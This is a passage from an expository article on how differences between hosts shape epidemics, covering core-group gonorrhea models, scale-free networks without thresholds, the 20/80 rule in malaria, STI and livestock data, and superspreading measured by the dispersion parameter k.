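If core members avoid one another entirely, gonorrhea dies out, even though they have as many partners as before. An infected core member still infects 5 people, but all 5 are noncore members, who rarely pass the infection back.

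At the other extreme, the core mixes only with itself and R0 is 5, which is 8.5 times the value for identical people. Yet fewer people are infected than under proportionate mixing. Four fifths of the core have gonorrhea at any one time, so most of their encounters are with people who already have it, and the infection can't spread outside the core. The largest number of people are infected somewhere in between, where the core mixes with itself enough to sustain a lot of infection and with others enough to spread it to them.

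A survey of partner numbers is not enough to estimate R0, because the same answers are compatible with all four rows. To choose between the rows, researchers would also need to ask about the partners' partners.

### Networks with no threshold

A network model replaces contact rates with fixed links between particular hosts. A host's degree, the number of links it has, takes the place of c. If links join hosts at random, given each host's degree, a link is more likely to lead to a host with many links, so R0 is again proportional to the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree.

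A host that caught the infection through one of its links can't use that link to infect somebody new, at least at first, so a host with three links has only two left. This hardly matters when hosts have 50 links on average, but *Epidemic Dynamics on Random and Scale-Free Networks* shows that a naive expression for R0 can be inaccurate when hosts have few links on average, and offers a simulation method instead.

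This formula has also been applied to computer viruses. In *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) examined reports of 814 viruses between 1996 and 2000. Strains typically survived 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. Yet each surviving virus infected only a tiny fraction of computers. This is the same puzzle as with gonorrhea, since it would be an odd coincidence if every surviving virus had an R0 barely above 1.

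Their explanation was that a few computers had an enormous number of connections. In a scale-free network, the fraction of hosts with k links is proportional to k raised to a negative power, usually between −2 and −3. If the power is −3, hosts with 200 links are an eighth as common as hosts with 100, but the square of their number of links is four times as large. Each tenfold range of links, from 10 to 100, from 100 to 1,000 and so on, adds the same amount to the mean of the squares. In an infinitely large network that mean is infinite, and so are CV² and R0, however weakly the infection spreads.

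Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested this by simulation. They built networks of up to 8.5 million hosts by adding one host at a time and linking it to three others, favoring hosts that already had many links. They infected half of the hosts and let infection and cure continue until the number of infected hosts stabilized. As they lowered the rate of transmission, the infected fraction fell very fast, but they found no threshold below which the infection died out. They concluded that infections can persist on such networks however slowly they spread.

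*On the spread of viruses on the internet*, which describes the original equations as non-rigorous, analyzes networks grown in a similar way mathematically and also finds that any positive rate of spread has a real chance of causing an epidemic. In *Absence of Epidemic Threshold in Scale Free Networks*, Boguñá and colleagues (2003) found that an infinite scale-free network has no threshold even if its best-connected hosts link mainly to poorly connected ones, as they do on many real networks. In a population with two groups, this pattern can slow an infection enough to bring the threshold back. In the gonorrhea model, for example, R0 fell below 1 when core members avoided each other.

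The best-known reply came from Robert May and Alun Lloyd in 2001, and May restated it five years later. He was worried about applying the no-threshold result outside computing, where some enthusiasts had inferred from it that HIV might be practically impossible to control. May thought this was wrong for several reasons. The evidence that sexual networks are scale-free was shaky. Real populations are finite, so CV² and R0 are finite too, and a threshold exists. Even with an infinite R0, an infection that spreads weakly reaches very few hosts.

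A rough calculation for the simulated type of network, with three links per newcomer, suggests that finite size keeps the supposedly infinite multiplier, 1 + CV², fairly small. With a million hosts, the best-connected one has about 3,000 links, against an average of 6, and the multiplier is about 3.5. That is only slightly larger than the 3.25 in the earlier example, where one host in ten was eleven times as active as the rest. With a billion hosts, the multiplier is still only about 5.2.

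Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani put the internet's power at a slightly different value, about −2.5, for which the same calculation gives a multiplier of more than 30 for a million hosts and more than 300 for a billion. May's point still holds because these multipliers are finite, but that is little comfort when the threshold is 300 times lower than the average number of links would imply. The multiplier depends heavily on whether something limits the number of links a single host can have.

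When hosts can catch an infection again, the mean-square formula can underestimate how easily it persists. A host with thousands of links infects many of its neighbors, recovers, and soon catches the infection back from one of them. A single hub and its neighbors can therefore keep an infection going, much like a core group with one member, unless the hub becomes immune. In the network of a million hosts, this becomes possible once the rate of transmission along each link is about 1.8% of the rate of cure. The mean-square formula puts the threshold at about 4.8%, and for identical hosts with six links each it would be about 17%.

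May's last and strongest argument is that very few hosts become infected when transmission is weak. If identical hosts would have an R0 of r, he puts the infected fraction of a scale-free population at roughly e to the power −2/r when r is small. That is about 2% for an r of 0.5, about 45 hosts in a million for 0.2, and about two in a billion for 0.1. Below some value of r, the epidemic exists only in the mathematics of infinite networks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's own equation contains the same exponential. They presented the tiny number of infected hosts as good news that balanced the bad news of a missing threshold, and used it to explain the low levels of computer viruses. They and May disagreed mostly about what to conclude from the missing threshold. In an infinite scale-free network, the minimum transmission rate needed to reach R0 = 1 falls to zero, but the threshold is still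 R0 = 1.

### A high R0 without a large epidemic

In a population of identical hosts who can be reinfected, an R0 of 1.25 means that 20% are infected at equilibrium. In the core-noncore model with the same R0, only 4.2% are infected, because preemption within the core stops the growth early.

With lasting immunity, the most exposed hosts catch the infection early and then can no longer catch or spread it. Suppose R0 would be 0.8 if all hosts were identical. In the population where 10% of hosts have 5.5 times the average susceptibility and infectiousness, R0 is instead 2.6, so the infection spreads. By the time 15% of all hosts have had it, it has reached about 65% of the highly exposed hosts but only 9% of the others. The remaining susceptible hosts are mostly poor transmitters, and each new case now infects fewer than one other host on average.

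Identical hosts with an R0 of 2.6 would reach this turning point, which epidemiologists call the herd immunity threshold, only after 62% had been infected. The epidemic doesn't end there, because the hosts infected at that point still infect others, though in declining numbers. It eventually reaches 29% of hosts in the unequal population, but would reach 90% if all hosts were identical. An analyst who correctly estimated R0 from the early cases but assumed that all hosts were alike would therefore predict an epidemic three times too large.

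Bootsma and colleagues derive general formulas for this effect when susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for unequal quantities. With an R0 of 2.5, identical hosts reach herd immunity after 60% have been infected. If susceptibility has a CV² of 1 and all hosts are equally infectious, the figure drops to 37%. If infectiousness varies along with susceptibility, it drops to 26%. They warn that this is not a universal rule, and point to a model with households in which differences between hosts have the opposite effect.

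These comparisons hold R0 fixed. Someone who wants to know whether inequality makes an epidemic worse may prefer to hold the average host fixed, and then the answer changes. El Khalifi's equations give the following results for populations with lasting immunity, where "unequal" always means that a tenth of hosts are at 5.5 and the rest at 0.5:

| Population | R0 if identical hosts have 0.8 | Eventually infected | R0 if identical hosts have 2 | Eventually infected |
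|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical hosts | 0.8 | 0% | 2 | 80% |
| Unequal infectiousness only | 0.8 | 0% | 2 | 80% |
| Both unequal, but unrelated | 0.8 | 0% | 2 | 39% |
| Both unequal, in the same hosts | 2.6 | 29% | 6.5 | 59% |
| Infectious hosts well protected | 0.44 | 0% | 1.1 | 18% |

Inequality between hosts can cause an epidemic that would not otherwise occur when the average host transmits weakly. If the average host transmits strongly, the same inequality more than triples R0 but reduces the share of hosts infected from 80% to 59%. The infection spreads much faster at first, but 90% of hosts have half the average susceptibility, and many of them escape infection.

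The third and fourth rows show the two effects separately. Unequal susceptibility alone shrinks the epidemic from 80% to 39%, because the most susceptible hosts are soon used up. If the more susceptible hosts are also more infectious, the figure rises to 59%. El Khalifi proves more generally that, if the distribution of each trait stays the same, a stronger positive association between the two never makes the epidemic smaller, and that the epidemic is largest when hosts rank in the same order on both.

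The balance between the two effects depends on how unequal the hosts are. El Khalifi also proves that a small amount of variation in susceptibility increases the size of an epidemic when more susceptible hosts also tend to be more infectious, as long as R0 would be above 1 if all hosts were identical. Large variation can reverse this if it leaves many hosts almost impossible to infect, since the epidemic can't grow larger than the fraction of hosts it can reach. The paper also gives an example meant to show that more variation in susceptibility can enlarge an epidemic even when susceptibility and infectiousness are negatively correlated, but the covariances in its two populations are zero and slightly positive. Solving the equations for these populations also gives the opposite ranking, with 42% infected in the less variable population and about 36% in the more variable one.

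Even the simpler claim that unequal susceptibility shrinks epidemics depends on what is held constant. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, among populations with the same average susceptibility and equal infectiousness, the one with identical hosts has the largest epidemic. But one could equally well compare populations with the same average resistance, meaning the amount of exposure a host withstands before it becomes infected, which is proportional to 1 divided by its susceptibility. If half of the hosts have a susceptibility of 0.5 and half have 1.5, their average resistance equals that of identical hosts with a susceptibility of 0.75. The unequal population starts with a higher R0 than those identical hosts, and may well have the larger epidemic.

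## The 20/80 rule: what was measured and what it means

Using the 1 + CV² formula requires knowing how unequal the contact rates of real hosts are. By the mid-1990s, few studies had measured contact across a whole population, or even a representative sample of one. Woolhouse and colleagues gathered ten data sets that did, and calculated how much each host contributed to R0. In nine of them, removing the top 20% of hosts lowered R0 by more than 80%, a pattern they called the 20/80 rule. The tenth also met this threshold, but it is an unusual case in which the threshold is too easy to meet.

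### Ten data sets

The infections were malaria, sexually transmitted diseases, sandfly-borne leishmaniasis in dogs, and schistosomiasis, which people catch from worms in water where infected snails live.

| Infection and place | What researchers counted | R0 relative to identical hosts | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leishmaniasis, Brazil | Sandflies at 60 households, one night each | 3.4 | 0.82 |
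| Malaria, Papua New Guinea | Mosquitoes at 477 households, up to 9 nights each | 3.9 | 0.86 |
| Malaria, Tanzania | Mosquitoes at 50 households, over 15 nights each on average | 3.7 | 0.87 |
| Schistosomiasis, three villages in Mali | Water contacts of 883 people | 2.4 to 3.8 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Schistosomiasis, two farms in Zimbabwe | Water contacts of 1,015 people | 3.0 and 3.4 | 0.83 and 0.86 |
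| HIV, Britain | Sexual partners of 15,111 adults over four years | 13.8 | 0.94 |
| Bacterial infections such as gonorrhea, France | New sexual partners of adults over one year | 12.0 | 0.91 |

The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all hosts contribute equally to R0 and close to 1 when one host contributes nearly all of it.

For water contacts and sexual partners, each person's contribution to R0 is proportional to the square of their contact rate. For insects, each household's contribution is the square of its share of the insects, divided by its share of the hosts. If a household has 2% of a village's people and 10% of its mosquitoes, it contributes 0.1²/0.02 = 0.5. If the other mosquitoes are spread evenly over everyone else, the rest of the village contributes 0.9²/0.98 = 0.83. R0 is then 1.33 times what it would be if mosquitoes were spread evenly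 over the whole village, and the household accounts for 38% of it.

Woolhouse and colleagues then ranked the hosts by their contribution to R0 and set the contributions to zero one at a time, starting with the largest. The 20/80 rule describes how much of R0 remains after this has been done for the top 20% of hosts.

These steps depend on three assumptions. First, each host's chance of catching the infection must be perfectly correlated with its chance of passing it on; otherwise, squaring the contact rate would be wrong. Second, contact must be a good stand-in for transmission. In Brazil, for example, the number of sandflies in a light trap in the chicken shed represents the number that bite the household's dogs, and all dogs in a household count as equally exposed. Third, removing a host must leave the contributions of the others unchanged. This assumption fails if a mosquito that can no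 longer bite its usual victim bites the neighbors instead.

### The French exception

Only 13% of the French adults had any new partner during the year. The others contributed nothing to R0 over that period, so removing that 13% would bring R0 to zero, and there is no meaningful top 20% to remove. The French data are therefore consistent with the rule and, if anything, show more concentration than it requires.

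Some of that concentration comes from the length of the period surveyed. The British figures cover four years, which Woolhouse and colleagues considered appropriate for HIV, and the French figures cover one year, which suits shorter-lasting infections such as gonorrhea. Over a longer period, more French adults would have had a new partner.

A short survey also makes chance look like a difference between people. Suppose all adults in a country are equally likely to start a new relationship, and chance alone decides who does so this year. If 13% have at least one new partner, the average is 0.14 new partners per adult. For random events like these, CV² is 1 divided by the average, or about 7. A researcher would conclude that inequality multiplies R0 by 8 and that 13% of adults account for all of it, although the adults don't differ.

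France is unlike that country, since its CV² was 11 and people surely do differ in how often they change partners. But the example shows that a population can pass the 20/80 test by chance when most hosts have a count of zero. Such chance differences don't raise R0, because they don't last.

### How much inequality the rule requires

Woolhouse and colleagues also asked how unequal hosts must be for the rule to hold. They tried a log-uniform distribution, in which equal numbers of hosts have contact rates between 1 and 2, between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on up to some maximum. The rule held when CV² exceeded 1.083, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.74. At that point the most exposed hosts have more than 50 times the contact rate of the least exposed. K. Dietz sent them a calculation putting the threshold at 1.109 for a gamma distribution. All ten data sets had a CV² above 1.

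A CV² above about 1.1 does not guarantee that the 20/80 rule holds. The core-noncore model of gonorrhea has a CV² of 1.125, which passes both thresholds, but it doesn't satisfy the rule. For every 51 people, the one core member contributes 5² = 25 and the 50 noncore members together contribute 50 × 0.5² = 12.5, so the core, at 2% of the population, supplies 67% of R0. The next 18% of people are all noncore members, who add only about 6%. The top 20% therefore supply 73% of R0, less than the 80% the rule requires.

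A log-uniform population with the same CV² would have met the rule, with the top 20% supplying 81% of R0. Activity in that population falls off gradually, so people at the 10th or 15th percentile from the top still contribute a good deal. In the gonorrhea model, activity drops by a factor of ten after the first 2%, and everyone below that point is alike. The top 2% supply two thirds of R0, which is more concentrated than the rule describes, but the remaining third is spread thinly over the other 98%, so the top 20% supply less than 80%.

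CV² alone determines whether a population satisfies the rule only when CV² is very low or very high. The lowest value that can satisfy the rule is 0.56, which occurs when a fifth of hosts are four times as active as the rest. The active fifth then contribute 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 and the others 0.8 × 1² = 0.8, which are exactly 80% and 20% of the total.

At the other extreme, a population can fail the 20/80 rule with a CV² of almost 5.25. This happens if 60% of hosts have no contacts, nearly 40% all have the same moderate number, and a tiny group has so many contacts that it supplies just under 60% of R0. The top 20% then consist of the tiny group and about half of the moderate hosts, and together they supply just under 80% of R0. Above 5.25, every population passes. The British and French surveys, with a CV² of about 13 and 11, are well above this. The other eight data sets lie between the two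 extremes, where passing also depends on the shape of the contact distribution.

The Gini index has a similar limitation. Woolhouse and colleagues note that data can't satisfy the rule if the index is below 0.60, but a higher value doesn't guarantee that they do. The index is 0.65 in the gonorrhea model.

We also learn little about R0 from knowing that a population satisfies the rule. R0 is 2.1 times that of identical hosts in a log-uniform population that only just satisfies the rule, and 13.8 times in the British survey, but both would be reported as "20/80".

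### Three claims with one name

The 1997 rule describes what share of R0 different hosts contribute. Other writers use the name, or the same two numbers, for different claims. *Co‐Infection, but Not Infection Intensity, Increases Shedding in a Gastrointestinal Helminth*, a 2025 study of a gamebird parasite, describes the rule as 20% of hosts causing 80% of infections. In *Individual variation in Plasmodium vivax malaria risk*, Corder, Arez and Ferreira (2023) apply it to the finding that 20% of people suffer about 80% of malaria episodes. They also apply it to infected people in the Brazilian Amazon, 20% of whom cause an estimated 79 to 93% of transmission to mosquitoes.

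Even in a simple population, some of these claims can be true while others are false. The table compares the gonorrhea model with the population in which a fifth of hosts are four times as active as the rest. It assumes proportionate mixing and an early outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible.

| Claim | A fifth of hosts four times as active | Gonorrhea model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of R0 supplied by the top 20% of hosts | 80% | 73% |
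| Share of new infections caused by the top 20% of cases | 32% | 68% |
| Share of infections caught by the top 20% of hosts | 50% | 32% |

In the left-hand population, the 1997 rule holds exactly, but the other two claims are badly wrong. The active fifth have half of all contacts, so they catch half of the infections. Because active hosts make up half of the cases, the top 20% of cases include fewer than half of the infected active hosts and cause only 32% of the next infections. The figures for cases are averages for each type of host, and chance makes the actual numbers more unequal.

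If 20% of hosts supply 80% of R0, a health department could in principle identify them before anyone is infected. That may not be possible when 20% of cases cause 80% of infections, because those people, such as men with symptomless gonorrhea, may not stand out until they are infected.

A count of who falls ill is even weaker evidence, because it records who gets infected but not whom they infect. Corder and colleagues present data from a malaria hotspot in the Amazon, where people had an average of 0.62 episodes over 33 months. If everyone had faced the same risk, 54% would have had no episodes by chance. The actual figure was 67%, and the variance was more than twice what chance would produce. So some people were at higher risk, but this doesn't show how many others they infected. The estimate for transmission to mosquitoes came from a separate calculation, which used parasite levels in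 the blood and took age as a guide to how often mosquitoes bite a person.

### Mosquito bites that do and don't repeat

Since 1997, researchers have tested the rule most carefully on malaria. Woolhouse and colleagues reported that largely the same households in Tanzania and Papua New Guinea had the most mosquitoes over time, but they had no such information on water contact or sexual partners. Cooper, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto rules for malaria super-spreaders and super-spreading*, examined whether the same households kept having the most mosquitoes in three districts of Uganda. They trapped mosquitoes every month in 330 houses, for 42 months in two districts and 69 months in the third.

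The mosquito counts appeared to fit the 20/80 rule. The largest 18% of counts contained 82% of the mosquitoes in Tororo, the largest 16% contained 84% in Kanungu, and the largest 15% contained 85% in Jinja. But the houses with the most mosquitoes changed from month to month, and changes in wind, rain and breeding sites may explain some of this. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimated how many mosquitoes each household attracted over the whole study, relative to the others in its district, and ranked the households by that estimate.

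| District | All counts, ranked by size | Households, ranked by their lasting tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Tororo | 18% had 82% of mosquitoes | 41% had 59% |
| Kanungu | 16% had 84% | 27% had 73% |
| Jinja | 15% had 85% | 28% had 72% |

The concentration of bites also varied with the amount of malaria. When mosquitoes were scarcest, about 10% of households received 90% of the bites in a month, and when they were most common, about 30% received 70%. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the 20/80 rule doesn't hold at every level of transmission, and that targeting the most bitten households would bring only modest gains.

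Their conclusion about lasting differences seems right, but R0 is more concentrated than bites. A person who receives four times as many bites contributes sixteen times as much to R0, so the 1997 rule can hold when bites are much less concentrated than 20/80. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the lasting differences would multiply R0 by 2.6 in Jinja, 2.73 in Kanungu and 1.46 in Tororo, which implies CV² values of 1.6, 1.73 and 0.46. The values for Jinja and Kanungu exceed the threshold for a gamma distribution, which Cooper and colleagues used for households, so the top 20% would supply more than 80% of R0. (Their fitted gamma curve for Jinja has a CV² of only 0.97, which would put the share just under 80%.) In Tororo, which had by far the most malaria, the CV² is too low for any distribution to satisfy the rule.

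The same conversion applies to deer mice, which carry a hantavirus that also infects people. *Food availability leads to more connected contact networks* (2023) found that 20% of the mice had 50% of the contacts, compared with 77% in earlier work by Clay and colleagues. If the mice within each group were equally active, the top 20% would each have four times as many contacts as the others, and a 50% share of contacts would give them exactly 80% of R0. These figures don't show how much virus the mice passed on, because biting is probably an important route of transmission and the researchers could detect only which mice were close together.

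Markwalter, Lapp and colleagues (2024), in *Plasmodium falciparum infection in humans and mosquitoes influence natural Anopheline biting behavior*, collected mosquitoes every week for 15 months from 75 households in western Kenya and matched the blood inside them to residents' DNA. They found that 20% of people received 86% of the bites. With only 720 matches for 588 people, some inequality was bound to arise by chance. They simulated random biting and got a Gini index of 0.51, against 0.82 in the real data, so chance explains only part of the concentration.

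Some of the remaining variation follows traits that last for years. Boys aged 5 to 15, who reported using bed nets the least, received about half of all bites that could have passed malaria on to a mosquito. The Kenyan data also show a limit to using contact as a measure of both susceptibility and infectiousness. People who had malaria received 25% more bites than people who didn't. If infection itself attracts mosquitoes, as earlier experiments suggest, the extra bites make infected people more infectious but did not make them more likely to catch malaria in the first place.

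With so few bites per person, it is hard to tell how unequal the most exposed people are. Kamber, Cavelan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring heterogeneity in mosquito exposure and attraction*, fitted two distributions to data on infectious bites from 81 people in Burkina Faso. The gamma distribution gave a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1.7 to 2.1, depending on the season. The lognormal distribution, which allows for more extreme individuals, gave 5.4 to 12.2. Under the 1 + CV² formula, the gamma figures would multiply R0 by about 4 to 6, and the lognormal figures by about 31 to 149.

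The gamma distribution fitted much better, so the lower figures are more credible. A single person with ten bites noticeably shifted the lognormal curve. Both distributions would comfortably satisfy the 20/80 rule, so someone who checked only the rule would miss that their R0 estimates differ by more than a factor of seven.

### Farms that buy and farms that sell

In livestock trade, researchers can measure a farm's risk of catching an infection separately from its risk of passing it on, so they don't have to assume the two are perfectly correlated. A farm risks catching an infection when it buys animals and passing it on when it sells them, and European governments record these movements. A farm's contribution to R0 is proportional to the number of farms it buys from multiplied by the number it sells to.

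*Epidemiological implications of the contact network structure for cattle farms* (Woolhouse, Shaw and colleagues, 2005) found no significant correlation between buying and selling on Scottish cattle farms. Unequal contacts therefore didn't raise R0, yet the farms still fitted the 20/80 rule. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose 30% of farms do all the buying, 30% do all the selling, and whether a farm buys is unrelated to whether it sells. Then 9% of farms do both. Only these farms can catch an infection and pass it on, so they supply all of R0, even though R0 is the same as if every farm bought and sold equally.

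Volkova, Howey and colleagues (2010), in *Sheep Movement Networks and the Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, analyzed every recorded movement between more than 15,000 Scottish sheep farms over four years. The average farm had between four and five suppliers a year and between four and five buyers, but the variance in the number of suppliers reached 1,303. The correlation between a farm's number of suppliers and its number of buyers was only about 0.1, so unequal contacts multiplied R0 by about 2 at most. With the first year's variances and a perfect correlation, the factor would have been about 13.

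The top 20% of farms nevertheless supplied 93 to 94% of R0. When Volkova and colleagues weighted each link by the number of sheep moved, the share rose to 99% and the multiplier to between 5 and 6. This weighting suits an infection that few animals carry. The same farms can therefore appear more or less unequal depending on what counts as a contact.

Swiss cattle farms are closer to the 1997 assumption. Vidondo (2018), in *Amplification of the basic reproduction number in cattle farm networks*, found that removing 11% of them would cut R0 by 80%. Farms that bought many animals also tended to sell many, possibly because specialized farms rear young animals and then return them or sell them on. The rank correlation was 0.64. Rank correlation is less sensitive to extreme farms than the linear correlation used in the sheep study, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

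Like the first Ugandan figures, these shares come from ranking hosts with the same data used to calculate their contributions. Volkova and colleagues also chose the top 20% from the previous year's records. A year later, about 30% of those farms had dropped out of the top group if links were weighted, and at least 35% if they weren't. Removing the farms chosen from the older records cut R0 by 85 to 94%, compared with 93 to 99% for those chosen from the current year's. The rule still held because a sheep farm's trading partners change less from year to year than the number of mosquitoes in a Ugandan house changes from month to month.

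## Superspreading and the chance that an outbreak dies out

Trade records show which farms are likely to spread an infection before any animal falls ill, but health officials have no such records for diseases that people pass on by coughing or touching. They usually find out afterwards who infected many others, by interviewing patients and their contacts. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, such interviews identified a few patients who had each infected many people. These patients had no obvious attributes in common that could have singled them out in advance, as Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz noted in their 2006 review.

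A year earlier, the same three researchers and P. E. Kopp had published *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, the paper on which most later work on superspreading builds. They asked what happens when some infected people are far more infectious than others but don't form a recognizable group.

### The offspring distribution and k

The 2005 paper used contact-tracing data for eight diseases that spread by direct, non-sexual contact: SARS, measles, smallpox, monkeypox, pneumonic plague, rubella, Ebola and a South American hantavirus. The data show how many others each patient infected. The offspring distribution gives the probabilities that one infected host infects 0, 1, 2 or more others.

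These counts would be somewhat unequal even if all patients were equally infectious. If each infected 1.5 others on average, 22% would infect nobody and 19% would infect three or more by chance alone. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events. But fewer than one patient in 200 would infect six or more, and real outbreaks often have many more such patients.

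Lloyd-Smith and his coauthors therefore gave each case its own expected number of infections, drawn from a gamma distribution. The actual number then varies around this expectation by chance. Together the two steps produce a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean R and a dispersion parameter k. R is the average number of infections per case under the conditions of the outbreak, and it equals R0 if everyone is susceptible and nobody has intervened. The variance is

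R + R²/k

The first term comes from chance and the second from differences between cases. As k grows very large, the second term vanishes and all cases become equally infectious. A k of 1 gives the distribution implied by the simplest epidemic equations, in which infections end at random and some last much longer than others. The smaller k is, the fewer cases cause most of the infections. With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.16, the variance is 1.5 + 14.1 = 15.6, and differences between cases account for about 90% of it.

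The value of 0.16 is the paper's estimate of k for SARS in Singapore, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.64. At that value, 73% of patients would be expected to infect fewer than one other person on average, and 6% more than eight. The table gives the estimates of k for five of the diseases and the share of transmission that a gamma distribution with each k assigns to the most infectious 20% of cases.

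| Disease | k | Share from the most infectious 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore | 0.16 | 88% |
| Smallpox, Europe | 0.37 | 71% |
| Monkeypox, Zaire | 0.58 | 62% |
| Pneumonic plague | 1.37 | 47% |
| Ebola, Uganda | 5.1 | 34% |

Of these five, only SARS reaches 80%. The Ebola estimate is the least certain. It makes transmission look almost even, but later data suggest a much smaller k.

The paper also proposed a definition of a superspreading event that accounts for chance. If everyone were equally infectious, the number of people infected by each case would follow a Poisson distribution with mean R. A case is a superspreading event if it infects more people than the 99th percentile of that distribution. This means more than 5 people for an R of 1.5, more than 8 for an R of 3, and more than 25 for an R of 15, which is typical of measles among unvaccinated people. Infecting 20 others would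 therefore count as a superspreading event for SARS but not for measles.

As k falls, superspreading events become more common and then rarer again. With an R of 1.5, superspreading events make up 0.5% of cases when all cases are equally infectious, 4.7% when k is 1 and 8.4% when k is 0.16. At a k of 0.01, they make up only 2.7%, because 95% of cases infect nobody. Taube, Miller and Drake (2022), in *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, found the same rise and fall in 39 reconstructed outbreaks of at least 20 cases each.

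### Unequal cases and an unchanged R0

In the 2005 model, every new case draws its infectiousness from the same distribution, no matter who infected it. Highly infectious people are no more likely than others to catch the disease, so k has no effect on R0. This is the main difference from a core group, whose members are overrepresented among the infected. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* (2023) points out that superspreaders need not be "super-receivers". In the recent mpox outbreak they often were, because the same people had many contacts in both directions. If superspreading has a biological basis instead, uninfected superspreaders don't run out early, so they can drive transmission throughout the epidemic.

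The formula for R0 shouldn't be used with k. Its factor 1 + CV² is meant for traits such as contact rate, and even then it needs the variation among all hosts, while k describes only those that became infected. For a gamma distribution, CV² is 1/k, a relationship that *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* uses to describe infectiousness. A k of 0.16 would therefore give a CV² of 6.25 and wrongly make the factor more than 7.

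These two kinds of variation can be very different. Suppose contact rates in a population follow a gamma distribution with a CV² of 4, and people mix proportionately. R0 is then five times what it would be if everyone had the average contact rate. But most early cases are very active people, who differ much less from one another than people in the whole population do, so k among them is 1.25. In general, if CV² in the population is 1/a, k among early cases is a + 1.

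So if lasting differences in contact rates follow a gamma distribution, they can never push k below 1, however much they raise R0. A k as low as that of SARS must have some other source, which could be biology or the circumstances people happened to be in while infectious. Contact rates may also have more extreme outliers than a gamma distribution allows.

### Most introductions fail

Suppose one infected person arrives in a population where everyone is susceptible. Let q be the chance that the resulting chain of infections eventually dies out. If the first person infects n others, each of them starts a new chain, and all n chains must die out, which has a probability of qⁿ. Averaging this over the offspring distribution must give q again, so

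q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The equation always has the solution q = 1. If R is above 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the chance of extinction. For an R of 1.5 and a k of 1, the equation becomes 1.5q² − 2.5q + 1 = 0, with solutions 1 and 2/3. Two thirds of introductions therefore die out, even though the average case infects 1.5 others. If all cases are equally infectious, the right-hand side becomes e^(−R(1 − q)), and the chance of extinction for the same R is 42%.

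| With R = 1.5 | Identical infectiousness | k = 1 | k = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case infects nobody | 22% | 40% | 69% |
| Outbreak dies out | 42% | 67% | 90% |
| Infections caused by the first case, if the outbreak survives | 2.1 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| New cases in the tenth generation, if the outbreak survives | 99 | 173 | 569 |
| Introductions needed for a 95% chance that one survives | 4 | 8 | 29 |

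The average number of new cases in the tenth generation, including outbreaks that died out, is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, in every column. When k is small, a few outbreaks produce nearly all of these cases, so each of them has to be large.

The third row shows where their size comes from. With a k of 0.16, an outbreak rarely survives unless it has a superspreading event early on, often caused by the first case. After that, it grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, like any other outbreak with the same R. The explosive growth that superspreading diseases are known for therefore happens early and doesn't last.

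An outbreak also becomes less likely to die out by chance as cases accumulate. If 50 people are infected at once, all 50 chains of transmission must die out, and with a k of 0.16 the chance of that is only about 0.5%.

Repeated introductions have much the same effect. A town that receives one infected traveler has a 90% chance of escaping an outbreak. With ten travelers, each starting an independent chain, the chance drops to 34%, and with 29 it is below 5%. In a place with busy transport links, a small k therefore mostly delays an outbreak.

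Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Endo and colleagues used this reasoning in reverse, to estimate k from outbreak sizes. In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020), they compared imported and local cases in countries that the virus had reached. Some countries had imported cases but little local spread. This is hard to explain if R0 is 2.5 and everyone is equally infectious, because only 11% of introductions would then die out. The paper estimated k at about 0.1, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2. At 0.1, the equation gives each introduction an 86% chance of dying out, so a country with ten imported cases would still have a 22% chance of avoiding an epidemic. The estimate depends on accurate counts of local cases, because a country that missed small clusters would look as if its introductions had died out.

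### A person, an event or bad luck

Superspreading can mean that a person infects unusually many others because of their behavior or biology, or that a setting, such as a crowded indoor room, allows many people to become infected at once. McKee, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two meanings in *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*. The person, the setting or both could explain why one person infected dozens of others at a choir practice in Washington State in March 2020.

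Superspreading events among identical people can produce the same offspring distribution as differences between people. Suppose everyone is equally infectious and equally sociable, but infections come in clusters. Each infected person causes 0.37 clusters on average, and cluster sizes vary widely around an average of four new infections. If cluster sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, the number of people each person infects follows exactly the negative binomial distribution with an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.16.

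More information is needed to separate the two. Quilty, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, simulated 10,000 infections using measured viral loads and surveys in which people in Britain reported their daily contacts. Total infectiousness over the course of an infection differed 73-fold between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, but differences in contacts contributed more to superspreading. When they gave everyone the same viral load and let only contacts vary, k was 0.11 to 0.74, depending on the period of the pandemic. When they evened out contacts and let only viral load vary, k was 1.5 to 1.9. With both varying, it was 0.11 to 0.51, close to the result for contacts alone.

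Timing explains much of this. The median person in the simulation was infectious for only two days, but most people had at least one day of high infectiousness. Many could have infected a roomful of people on the right day, but few were in a crowded room that day. Quilty and his coauthors conclude that superspreading is due more to differences in people's contacts, combined with the rise and fall of each person's infectiousness, than to some people being generally more infectious.

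The simulation draws infected people at random from the survey participants and assumes that everyone is equally susceptible. In reality, people with many contacts, such as those in core groups, would be overrepresented among the cases. Correcting this would probably make the simulated cases somewhat more alike and raise k, for the reason given above.

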